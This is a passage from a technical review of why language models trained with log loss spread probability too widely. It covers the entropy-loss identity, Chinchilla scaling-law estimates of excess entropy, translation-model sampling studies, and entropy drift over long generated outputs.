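The second factor is the gap between the maximum entropy and the targets' entropy. The layer can reproduce only a fraction $h/n$ of this gap. With $h = 128$ dimensions and $n = 2{,}048$ contexts, that fraction is one sixteenth, so the layer's predictions are almost uniform.

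According to this formula, the excess shrinks as the targets become more uncertain, because there is less structure for the model to miss. This is consistent with the finding of Zucchet and colleagues that ambiguous contexts are harder to learn, because they analyze contexts in which the good continuations are a small part of the vocabulary, as they usually are in real text.

### Tests on OLMo 2 and Pythia

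We can't check the full identity on real text because we don't know the text's entropy. But a model's entropy and log loss are easy to measure, and the identity implies that they are equal. It wasn't obvious that this would hold for real models, since developers usually stop training before the loss has converged.

Zucchet and Linderman tested two families of open models with public training data. They tested OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters at the end of each of two pretraining stages, using data from that stage. They also tested eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, using text from the beginning, middle and end of their single pass through the training corpus. For each model, they averaged entropy and log loss over about two million tokens. Entropy closely matched log loss in both families, and larger models had lower entropy and log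 loss.

The match failed in one case, after supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the same log loss but on a smaller set of example prompts and answers. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models satisfied the identity on the fine-tuning data but no longer did so on the pretraining data. This is expected, because fine-tuning moves the weights away from the minimum of the pretraining loss. More surprisingly, the models had already satisfied the identity on the fine-tuning data before they were trained on it, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

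Fine-tuning also lowered the models' entropy on both kinds of text. This is consistent with the loss inflating entropy, because the inflation is relative to the entropy of the training data, and fine-tuning answers vary much less than web text.

A perfect model would also pass the test, so the test doesn't measure how large the remaining KL is. It shows that the overall scale of the logits is about right and that, on average, any remaining KL takes the form of extra entropy. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability outside the data's support (onto text that never occurs) instead of being overconfident about likely tokens. The identity alone doesn't establish this leak, because the model with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has too much entropy even though all three of its words occur in the data. Zucchet and colleagues provide better evidence for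 a leak using artificial text, where they knew which words could follow.

### Calibrated and overdispersed at once

The identity holds on average over contexts, but a model can have less entropy than the data in a single context. Suppose again that a model cannot tell two equally common contexts apart. People always accept in context A and accept half the time in context B. Minimizing forward KL gives "accept" a probability of 0.75 in both. All values in the table are in nats.

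| | Entropy of data | Entropy of model | Excess | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.288 |
| Context B | 0.693 | 0.562 | −0.131 | 0.144 |
| Average | 0.347 | 0.562 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The excess equals the KL only in the last row. In context B the model's entropy is lower than it should be. Zucchet and Linderman show that the excess and the KL would be equal in every context if the model could adjust the scale of its logits separately for each one. A large network can do this approximately, but a model that can't distinguish A from B has to use the same scale for both.

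This model is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 75 per cent probability happen 75 per cent of the time. Across A and B together, people accept 75 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but is far less certain than someone who has looked at the sky. For a calibrated model, the excess entropy measures how much of the context's information about the next token the model fails to use.

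Every perfectly calibrated model satisfies the identity, because if outcomes follow $q$, the average of $-\log q$ is the entropy of $q$. An uncalibrated model can also satisfy it, since overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others.

When language models choose between a few answers in classification tasks, researchers often find them overconfident, meaning they are wrong more often than their probabilities imply. One reason this can happen despite the identity is that the identity applies to the training data. A model that has seen the same small training set many times might give one of two answers a probability of 0.99 on every question, so its entropy is 0.056 nats. If it is right on 99 per cent of the training questions, its log loss there is also 0.056 nats. If it is right on only 80 per cent of new questions, its log loss on those is 0.93 nats, and it is badly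 overconfident. In pretraining, most text is new to the model when it trains on it, so the difference in loss between old and new text should be much smaller.

Classification questions also make up a tiny part of the training contexts, so little can be inferred about them from the average. Many of the models researchers test have been fine-tuned too, and in OLMo 2 the identity no longer held on pretraining text after fine-tuning. A model can therefore be overconfident about exam answers and still spread probability too widely when it continues an ordinary web page.

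If training stops early, the slope $L'(1)$ may not be zero, and the average entropy can be higher or lower than the loss. The equality between entropy and loss also doesn't cover a model continuing its own output, because the contexts in both averages come from the training text.

### An estimate from scaling laws

By the identity, the excess entropy of a converged model is its log loss minus the entropy of text, which a scaling law can estimate. The formula fitted in the Chinchilla paper of 2022 predicts the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

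$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which the paper takes to be the entropy of natural text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies the formula to models of molecules and attributes the parameter term to finite capacity. If these interpretations are right, the last two terms add up to the forward KL, and therefore to the excess entropy.

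The original fit had $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data from one of the original paper's figures and refitted the formula, obtaining $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$. The table applies both fits to a small model, Chinchilla itself, and a medium-sized model trained for much longer, as is now common. The terms are in nats per token.

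| Parameters and training tokens | Fit | Parameter term | Data term | Total excess | Share due to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2022 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 40% |
| | 2024 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 2022 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 34% |
| | 2024 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 52% |
| 8 billion, 15 trillion | 2022 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 68% |
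| | 2024 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 85% |

The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. An excess of 0.16 nats makes this number 17 per cent too large, and the small model's excess of 0.71 nats roughly doubles it.

The first two models had 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla paper made standard. In the 2024 fit, about half of their excess comes from limited capacity. The third model had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and in both fits most of its excess comes from limited capacity. As developers train models of a given size on more text, limited capacity accounts for a larger share of the remaining spread.

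These figures are rough. The two fits give nearly the same parameter term but divide the rest of the loss differently between limited training data and the entropy of text. The refit's estimate of Chinchilla's total excess is more than a third lower than the original's, although their predictions of the loss itself differ by only 0.04 nats. The fits also used runs of up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and each of the last two models exceeds at least one of those limits.

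Later work confirms that the irreducible loss $E$ is hard to estimate precisely. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the models' published dimensions. Correcting the counts made no significant difference to the fit. But when they raised or lowered every model's count by up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, the estimate of $E$ ranged from 1.57 to 1.90 and that of $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.48. That range of $E$ is wider than Chinchilla's total excess loss under either fit.

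Leaving $E$ out does not solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that omitting this irreducible loss from a fit to six Pythia models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a particle physics fit of the same formula in which any irreducible loss from 0 to about 0.2 was consistent with the data.

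The estimates of the excess may also be too low, because the true entropy of text is probably below $E$. $E$ is the loss that the fitted models would approach if they were made ever larger, so it includes the loss from any pattern that all of them miss. For example, a model with a short context window cannot use distant text, whatever its size, but Scheibner and colleagues found that such text still lowered the loss. $E$ also depends on the corpus and on how the developers divide text into tokens, so the same value cannot be used for other models such as OLMo 2. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) therefore fits the formula again for the web corpus it uses.

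### More capacity as the remedy

If limited capacity causes much of the excess entropy, the obvious remedy is a larger model. Li and Malik argued for this in 2018 in reply to Huszár's case against maximum likelihood. They pointed out that a model has to trade precision for recall only if its capacity is fixed, so a larger model trained by maximum likelihood can improve its precision while keeping full recall.

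They had two further reasons for keeping an objective that doesn't drop modes. A larger model needs more data to fit its parameters, and a model that drops some modes wastes the data in them. Dropping modes also makes progress hard to judge, because better samples may only mean that the model no longer covers the difficult cases. Their evidence came from small image models, which they gave more capacity than was usual at the time and still described as somewhat underfitted.

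Later evidence from language models supports the direction of this argument. For example, the larger OLMo 2 and Pythia models have lower entropy. But the improvement is slow. With an exponent of 0.348, halving the parameter term takes about seven times as many parameters. Chinchilla would need roughly 500 billion parameters to remove 0.04 nats this way, without changing the data term. Cutting the parameter term to a tenth would take about 750 times as many parameters. Zucchet and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reduce the error on ambiguous contexts, but they expect some of the distribution to remain unlearned even at the largest scale.

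## Where the misplaced probability goes

The entropy identity gives the size of a converged model's excess entropy, but not which texts receive the extra probability. Those texts are hard to identify because a wide distribution can be correct. Suppose a model translating "Thank you" into German spreads probability over many outputs. Some of the spread may be real variety, since people write both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". Some may come from noise in the training data, such as pairs in which someone left the English untranslated. The rest is excess that the model has added, on outputs such as "Danke Dank" that nobody wrote.

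Only the excess, meaning probability beyond a text's frequency in the data, is overdispersion. A model that matched its data exactly would reproduce the data's variety and noise, and its entropy would equal that of the data. Users dislike noise as much as excess, but cleaning the training data can remove noise from even a perfect model's output. Excess can also fall on sensible text. The model that could not tell two invitations apart gave "decline" a probability of 40 per cent where people decline 1 per cent of the time, so 39 of those 40 percentage points were excess.

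### How little a large sample covers

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English–French model trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs. They sampled 10,000 translations of each validation sentence. The different translations in each sample together had, on average, only 24.9 per cent of the model's probability. Beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the k most likely partial translations at each step, found translations with a total of 14.6 per cent when k = 5 and 22.4 per cent when k = 200. The model translated well, and professional translators preferred its beam-search translation to a human one in 46.4 per cent of comparisons and the human one in 42.0 per cent.

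Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. On held-out sentences from the same sources as the training data, the samples covered an average of 16.4 to 57.8 per cent of the model's probability, depending on the direction. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9 to 9.1 per cent for the English and German models and 0.2 to 0.9 per cent for the Nepali and Sinhala models, which had much less training data. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which all 1,000 samples were different.

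| Direction | Held-out training data | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| German to English | 35.5 | 41.5 |
| English to Nepali | 18.5 | 52.1 |
| Nepali to English | 15.7 | 86.8 |
| English to Sinhala | 9.2 | 84.6 |
| Sinhala to English | 3.3 | 87.3 |

Low coverage alone doesn't show that a model is overdispersed. If a sentence involves ten independent choices between two equally good wordings, it has 1,024 translations, and 1,000 samples from a perfect model would cover about 62 per cent of the probability. With twenty such choices, there are about a million translations, and 1,000 samples would cover about 0.1 per cent.

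Coverage for Nepali and Sinhala falls on the test sets, whose sentences may be longer or less formulaic. But these sentences are unlikely to have enough additional acceptable translations to explain the whole fall. Much of the extra spread on unfamiliar text is probably due to the models' uncertainty after training on few similar sentences.

Eikema and Aziz defend maximum-likelihood training. They argue that many faults attributed to translation models come from searching for the single most likely output. Their samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length, word frequencies and word order, whereas beam search produced translations that were usually too short and used words in less typical proportions. Earlier work had found that the most likely output is often an empty string, but empty translations were rare in their samples. When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence, at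 most a third of the sentences for any translation direction had an empty translation, and then only about once, so empty translations made up no more than about 0.04 per cent of the samples.

### Why one translation per sentence is not enough

Ott and colleagues also found that the model closely matched the data in several checks. All but very rare words appeared in samples about as often as in human translations. In another test, they replaced each of ten words throughout the training data with one of two substitutes at a known rate, then trained a new model. Its samples closely matched that rate, while beam search used the more common substitute too often.

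They also tested calibration on whole translations. They took the 200 translations that beam search found for each sentence and compared their total probability with how often the human translation was among them. The two figures agreed well, so the human translation fell outside the set about as often as the model predicted, which was more than three quarters of the time.

But good calibration doesn't rule out overdispersion, as the merged contexts showed. These checks use one human translation per sentence, so they can't tell whether people translate a sentence in many ways or all translate it the same way and the model fails to predict that translation. The comparisons by Eikema and Aziz have the same limitation because they average over many sentences.

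Researchers need several human translations of the same sentence to tell whether a model's translations vary too much. Ott and colleagues collected ten new human translations for each of 500 sentences and measured the BLEU overlap between two translations of the same sentence. Two human translations scored 44.5 on average for French and 32.1 for German, while two samples from the model scored 28.6 and 24.2. The lower overlap means that the models' translations varied more than people's.

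Part of this difference could come from noise in the training data, since the ten translators worked more carefully than whoever produced its web text. But untranslated copies of the source can't explain much of the difference. If 2 per cent of otherwise human translations were copies that had no overlap with the rest, the French score would fall only from 44.5 to about 42.7. Loose or partial translations could account for more, but nobody counted them.

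They also compared each French sample with the most similar of the ten human translations. The 200 samples scored 39.1 on average, compared with 65.7 for the five translations from a narrow beam search. For each sentence, the samples were closest to 7.4 different human translations on average, while the beam-search translations were closest to only 1.9. The samples therefore had better recall but worse precision, as we would expect from a mass-covering model.

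For one sentence, the training data contained enough translations to estimate the true distribution. "(The President cut off the speaker)" occurred almost 800 times with 36 different French translations, and the model's probabilities closely matched their frequencies. Maximum likelihood can therefore reproduce real variety when the training data contain enough examples of it, although a short stock phrase is an easy case.

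### Copied sentences as a test of noise

Between 1.1 and 2.0 per cent of the training pairs in the two main datasets were copies, in which the "translation" was mostly the source sentence's own words. The English–French model gave a low probability to starting with the first source word, roughly in line with how often copies occurred. But after about three copied words, it was almost certain to continue copying.

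Beam search made the problem worse, returning copies for 3.5 per cent of sentences with a beam of 20. The probability of a good translation is divided among thousands of possible strings, so a copy, which is a single string, can be more likely than any one of them even if its probability is only 1 or 2 per cent. Ott and colleagues note that this could happen even with a model that matched the data perfectly.

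They then ran a controlled experiment on an English–German dataset without copies, replacing a known share of the translations with the source sentence. When this share was low, the samples contained too few exact copies. They also contained partial copies, which did not occur in the training data. Together, the exact and partial copies matched the share of translations replaced, so the model had learned the right total amount of copying but had put some of the probability of exact copies on partial ones. When the share was high, the models produced too many exact copies.

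Ott and colleagues suspected that neural translation models are too smooth to give probability to one string without also giving some to similar strings, but they did not test this explanation.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

Even ten translations are too few to give a good estimate of the probability of one particular sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a language model as the source of the data. They trained GPT-2-medium from scratch on 1.5 million English sentences from the web, then treated its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as a language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence.

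They trained new models on a million of its sentences: GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as GPT-2-small. They then tested each one on 500,000 fresh sentences and defined its error on a sentence $x$ as

$$\text{error}(x)=\log q(x)-\log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the artificial language and $q$ the trained model. A negative error means that the model gives the sentence too little probability.

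All the models underestimated the probability of most test sentences. Any model that differs from $p$ does so on average, even one that is too narrow, because the mean log-probability error over sentences from $p$ is minus the forward KL. The more informative results are that the error was worse for rarer sentences and that the models did not overestimate the most common ones. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors at each token can add up, but the error on long sentences was larger than the average error per token multiplied by their length.

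Since probabilities sum to one, the missing probability had to be on other strings. LeBrun and colleagues looked for it by applying up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, each of which swapped two tokens or deleted, inserted or replaced one. They scored the resulting 15 million strings with a GPT-2-medium trained on 30 million sentences. The model underestimated the probability of the original sentences, was about right for lightly edited ones and overestimated heavily edited ones. Even when an original sentence and a heavily edited one were equally rare in the artificial language, the model gave the original too little probability and the edited one too much. It also overestimated most strings of randomly chosen tokens, which fits the near-uniform part that Hewitt and colleagues attribute to language models.

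The experiment shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates each string's probability, but not how much total probability it gives to scrambled strings. If a string's log probability is −300 in the language and −250 in the model, the model overestimates its probability by a factor of $e^{50}$ but still almost never produces it. There are so many such strings that their total probability could be considerable. Drawing samples from the trained model and scoring them under the artificial language would give a better estimate of what the model generates.

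LeBrun and colleagues also varied the entropy of the language by sampling from its source at temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15. GPT-2-medium made smaller errors on the higher-entropy languages at nearly every level of sentence probability. This agrees with Zucchet and Linderman's formula, in which the excess shrinks as the targets become more uncertain. Sentence length may explain part of it, since errors accumulate over fewer tokens in a shorter sentence. Judging from the models' perplexities (the exponential of the log loss per token), a sentence with a log probability of −100 has about 40 tokens in the lowest-entropy language and fewer than 20 in the highest-entropy one.

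### Spread without a shortage of capacity

Limited capacity can't explain GPT-2-medium's errors in this experiment. It had the same architecture as the source model, which defined the language, and a temperature of 0.85 only rescales the logits, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the language exactly. GPT-2-small was smaller than the source model and the LSTM had a different architecture, so capacity may have contributed to their errors. Yet GPT-2-medium was only slightly better than GPT-2-small, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

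By about the fifth pass through the million training sentences, GPT-2-medium gave those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still underestimated the test sentences. Repeated training on a sentence raises its probability, so the match on the training sentences doesn't show that the model had learned the language. A model that had memorised the whole training set would give each training sentence a probability of about one in a million, or a log probability of −13.8. Three typical sentences from the language have true log probabilities between −17 and −41, so a model that had completely memorised sentences like these would overestimate them. The difference between training and test sentences suggests that finite data is the main cause of the underestimation.

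As the models trained on 30 million sentences, 500,000 new ones at a time, their error on test sentences fell at first and then levelled off above zero. GPT-2-medium's perplexity on the artificial language fell from 25.4 to 21.6, or by about 0.16 nats per token. Since the model had enough capacity, the remaining error must come from finite data or imperfect training. Noise from training on sampled tokens is one possible cause.

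By contrast, training the LSTM on thirty times as much data lowered its perplexity only from 36.5 to 35.0, leaving its loss about 0.48 nats per token above GPT-2-medium's. A limit of the architecture, or of how well the researchers could train it, seems a more likely cause than a shortage of data.

The same pattern appeared when LeBrun and colleagues started from GPT-2 models already pretrained on real text, and when they used a pretrained model to define the language. They suspect that their artificial languages have less structure than real ones. If so, real text would be harder to learn, and a model of the same size would probably make larger errors on it.

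### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a direct repetition of LeBrun and colleagues' experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), which also used artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, each token depended on the previous 16, and a GPT with 6 million parameters could represent the language exactly. They trained 100 such models at each of 100 sample sizes and measured how often two tokens drawn independently in the same context would be identical.

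The models were too spread out with the smallest samples, where identical tokens were too rare, but too concentrated at most sample sizes, where identical tokens were too common. Finite data can therefore cause errors in either direction even when capacity is sufficient. The entropy identity does not rule this out, because it holds only on the training data. The measure also depends mainly on the most likely tokens. Spreading 1 per cent of a model's probability over a thousand wrong tokens would add only one in ten million to the chance of a match. The results therefore don't show whether these models gave probability to text outside the language.

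Krestnikov (2026) directly measured misplaced probability as a side result in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Small transformers were trained on worked arithmetic problems without errors, so each problem had only one correct continuation. Krestnikov compared the probability of that continuation with the probabilities of 18 strings containing specific errors. The correct continuation had 64.1 per cent of the combined probability in a model with 3.5 million parameters, 93.2 per cent with 12 million and 99.7 per cent with 86 million. In a separate set of runs tested on new problems, a model with 86 million parameters reached only 80.9 per cent. Here the misplaced probability fell on plausible wrong answers, as hedging would predict for a model that can't do the arithmetic. Each figure comes from only two training runs and excludes probability on any other strings.

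Larger models allow another clean test because their tokenisers divide any text into tokens in one fixed way. Other tokens could spell the same letters, but those spellings never occur in the training data, so any probability on them is excess. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that language models usually give such spellings little probability. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that ruling out the tokens that lead to them lowered the loss of OLMo 2 by only 0.00029 nats per byte with 1 billion parameters and 0.00021 with 7 billion. At about four bytes per token, this means that roughly 0.1 per cent of the probability at each position was on invalid tokens. Other models have a total excess of at least 0.16 nats per token according to the scaling laws, so if OLMo 2 is similar, nearly all of its excess is on tokens that are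 valid but wrong for the context.

Specialised models can leak far more probability. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) describes models that should write only grammatical labels and brackets but could choose any of about 32,000 tokens. They put 15.7 per cent of their probability on illegal tokens after training on planned speech and 11.7 per cent after training on spontaneous speech. If the 15.7 per cent were spread evenly over the illegal tokens, it would add 1.92 nats of entropy but only 0.17 nats of loss. By the entropy identity, a converged model that leaked probability this way would also have to make predictions that are too sharp elsewhere.

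*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes a similar combination in 14 language models of different families and sizes. The models concentrated probability on a few valid tokens, gave too little to other valid ones and spread some over a long tail of invalid tokens. Post-training may have caused some of the concentration, so the pattern can't be attributed to log loss alone. The models also gave some invalid tokens more probability than valid ones.

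## Why the spread grows over long outputs

During training, a language model predicts each token from a context that people wrote, but when it generates text, it has written part of the context itself. Suppose a model samples "moon" after "the cat sat on the". It must now continue a sentence that never occurs in its training data, so its predictions there never affected its log loss. If they are poor, the next token is more likely to be wrong too, and the context moves further from anything people write.

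Mistakes would accumulate even without this feedback. If a model put 1 per cent of its probability on nonsense at every position, about 63 per cent of its hundred-token outputs would contain at least one nonsensical token. But its entropy per token would stay the same from the beginning of an output to the end. Entropy rises along an output only if earlier mistakes make later predictions less certain.

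### How far entropy can drift

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proved a limit on how far the entropy of generated text can be from a model's log loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the forward KL per token, $T$ the length of the text and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. To rule out vanishingly small probabilities, they mix a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random text into the model. Its entropy per token then differs from its log loss by at most

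$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\Big(\ln M+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Big).$$

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) summarises this as a drift of up to about $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}$ at step $t$. The original formula is for the average over a whole text and includes the factor $\ln M$, but in both versions the possible drift grows with the square root of the length.

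The bound rules out very little for real models. Entropy per token cannot exceed $\ln M$, so the bound holds trivially once $2\varepsilon(T+1)$ reaches 1. For the bound to rule out anything for a text of 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0005 nats. Chinchilla's forward KL is 0.16 nats or more, according to the scaling laws.

Braverman and colleagues also give an example of the worst case. A model writes exactly as people do, except that at each of the $T$ words it has a probability of $1/T$ of switching to uniformly random words for the rest of the text. When $T$ is 1,000, this raises the log loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per word. But 63 per cent of the model's own outputs switch to random words, and 37 per cent of the words it generates are random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per word and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the model's average entropy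 is about 5.9 nats per word.

They then measured the drift in real models by having them continue human-written text and recording the entropy at each step across more than 500 samples. An LSTM had a perplexity of 58.3 on human text, but by step 700 of its own text its entropy was equivalent to a perplexity of 93.1, an increase of 0.47 nats per word. For GPT-2, perplexity rose from 23.7 to 61.2, or 0.95 nats per word. Two other models showed increases of 0.21 and 0.51. GPT-2's training corpus was not public, so they used New York Times articles as its human-written text. Some of its increase may have come from samples that shifted from newspaper prose to less predictable kinds of web text.

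### Entropy calibration in newer models

Cao and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on 19 newer models. They call a model entropy calibrated if the following difference is zero:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[-\tfrac1T\log q(y)\Big]}_{\text{entropy on generated text}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[-\tfrac1T\log q(y)\Big]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}.$$

The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families and had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of human writing and generated up to 1,024 more. The human writing came from Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories posted on Reddit (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests), with 5,000 examples from each.

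On human text, the log loss was nearly constant or fell slightly from one position to the next. On generated text, the entropy rose as generation went on, in every model family and on every dataset. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models for code.

Average entropy can rise even while many outputs stay coherent, if a growing minority become incoherent. In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, excerpts with medium entropy, around 2.5 nats per token, were mostly fluent. The excerpts with the highest entropy were incoherent, and one string of symbols and word fragments reached 7.6 nats per token, equivalent to a choice among about 2,000 equally likely tokens. The excerpts with the lowest entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data.

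Cao and colleagues generated text with the full models but calculated its probabilities with compressed, 4-bit versions, which makes the measured entropy somewhat too high. The mismatch also affects the log loss on human text, so it probably does not explain a gap that widens with length.

### A model of rare tokens

Cao and colleagues analysed a very simple model to predict whether larger models will drift less. It learns from $m$ tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It generates text by sampling tokens at their training frequencies. After it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails", and all later tokens come from a distribution with $C$ nats more entropy.

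If each step has a small probability $q$ of producing such a token, the expected entropy at step $t$ is

$$H_t=H_0+\big(1-(1-q)^t\big)\,C\;\approx\;H_0+q\,t\,C.$$

For example, if $q$ is one in 10,000 and $C$ is 5 nats, about a tenth of outputs have derailed by step 1,000, and the average entropy has risen by about 0.5 nats.

The value of $q$ depends on how many tokens appear exactly once in the training data. These are mostly tokens with a probability near $1/m$. Under the power law, such tokens have ranks around $m^{1/\alpha}$, so their number also grows as $m^{1/\alpha}$. Each makes up $1/m$ of the training data, which gives

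$$q\;\propto\;m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because larger samples keep adding new rare tokens. Cao and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset. They compared the predicted exponent with the one that best fit the change in calibration error with model size.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
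|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to $m^{-0.10}$, so removing 90 per cent of it takes $10^{10}$ times as much data. With the exponent predicted for code, it takes about 1,000 times as much. Across today's model sizes, the improvement on text is modest but not negligible. Qwen2.5-72B has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest model in its family, and with an exponent of −0.13, that increase cuts the error roughly in half.

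The agreement between theory and measurement is encouraging but weak. It rests on only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more are needed to establish the relationship. The formula also requires $\alpha$ above 1, since otherwise the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary cannot sum to one. The positive exponent for WikiText is therefore best understood as a prediction of no improvement.

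A bigger problem is that the theory concerns the amount of training data, while the fits concern the number of parameters, so comparing them assumes that developers increase both in proportion. The Pythia models break this assumption because they all made a single pass through the same corpus. Their improvement on code must come from something the rare-token model leaves out, such as capacity. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because developers finished their pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but the details are not public.

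The simple model also has no overdispersion at the start, because it produces rare tokens exactly as often as they occurred in its training data. Human text contains rare tokens too, so if they were enough to derail a real model, its log loss on human text would also rise with position. Cao and colleagues found that it does not. Perhaps the human words that follow a rare token let the model recover, or perhaps the tokens that derail real models are wrong for their context as well as rare.

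### Why entropy matches log loss in one setting and not the other

Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy closely matches log loss in Pythia models, while Cao and colleagues found a growing gap between them in the same family. These results are compatible because Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy in human-written contexts, and Cao and colleagues measured it on the models' own text. At the first generated token, the whole context is still human-written, so entropy should be close to log loss. The gap grows as the model's own tokens fill the context.

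The entropy identity does not extend to generated text because its proof rescales each position's logits separately. Rescaling can make "moon" less likely in general, but it cannot account for the confused text that would follow. Accounting for that text would require raising the probability of each whole text to some power $s$ and normalising over all possible texts. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best value of $s$ makes the entropy of generated text equal to the log loss without raising the loss, but nobody can compute the required sum over all possible texts.

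They therefore tried an approximation that adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the next prediction would be. It lowered the perplexity of the LSTM's generated text by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues extend the idea to the entropy of all the remaining text. They prove that the adjustment would remove nearly all of the calibration error without raising the log loss, if another model could predict this future entropy accurately. They call their procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Still, the proof suggests that a model could in principle keep its current log loss without its entropy rising as the output gets longer. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises the log loss, and instruction tuning did the same in most of the model families they tested.

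### Mass covering and exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on text written by humans and generating from text the model wrote itself. In the rare-token model, entropy rises by about $qC$ per step, where $q$ is the chance of leaving familiar text and $C$ is how much less certain the model is afterwards. Mass covering mainly affects $q$, and exposure bias mainly affects $C$. Because the growth is the product of $q$ and $C$, reducing either to zero would stop it, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage is due to each.

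An example shows how mass covering can raise $q$. Suppose one model writes only sensible texts of 100 tokens, but underestimates the probability of a kind of text that makes up 1 per cent of the data by 1 nat per token. A second model covers every kind of text in the right proportion, but puts 1 per cent of its probability on nonsense at every position. Both have a forward KL of about 1 nat per text, so their log losses are nearly equal, yet 63 per cent of the second model's outputs contain nonsense. If the first model underestimated those texts more severely, training would favour the second.

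*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how such errors depend on length. It measures the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. This distance limits how much worse the model's outputs can be on any bounded measure of quality. If the model family contains the true distribution, the distance shrinks as the number of training texts grows, and the upper bound on it does not increase with text length. So, given enough data and capacity, training only on human contexts does not by itself make errors grow with length.

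When capacity is limited, the trained model's squared distance can exceed that of the best model in the family by a factor that grows with the length $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this factor is at most roughly proportional to $T\ln W$, where $W$ is the largest factor by which any model in the family underestimates a token's probability. The $\ln W$ comes from log loss's heavy penalty for giving low probability to what people write, which causes mass covering. The $T$ comes from learning token by token. They prove that any method that minimises a separate loss at each token can have a factor proportional to length, including some methods that train on the model's own outputs. Changing the divergence at each token would therefore not remove the growth with length in the worst case, though that case is quite artificial because its best model has an error of only $2^{-T}$.

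Cutting off unlikely tokens at each step should reduce $q$ directly. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) describes how entropy falls as the output gets longer when the decoder truncates the vocabulary this way. This fits the idea that unlikely tokens start the drift, although the observation comes from reinforcement learning research, not from a comparison on Cao and colleagues' tasks.

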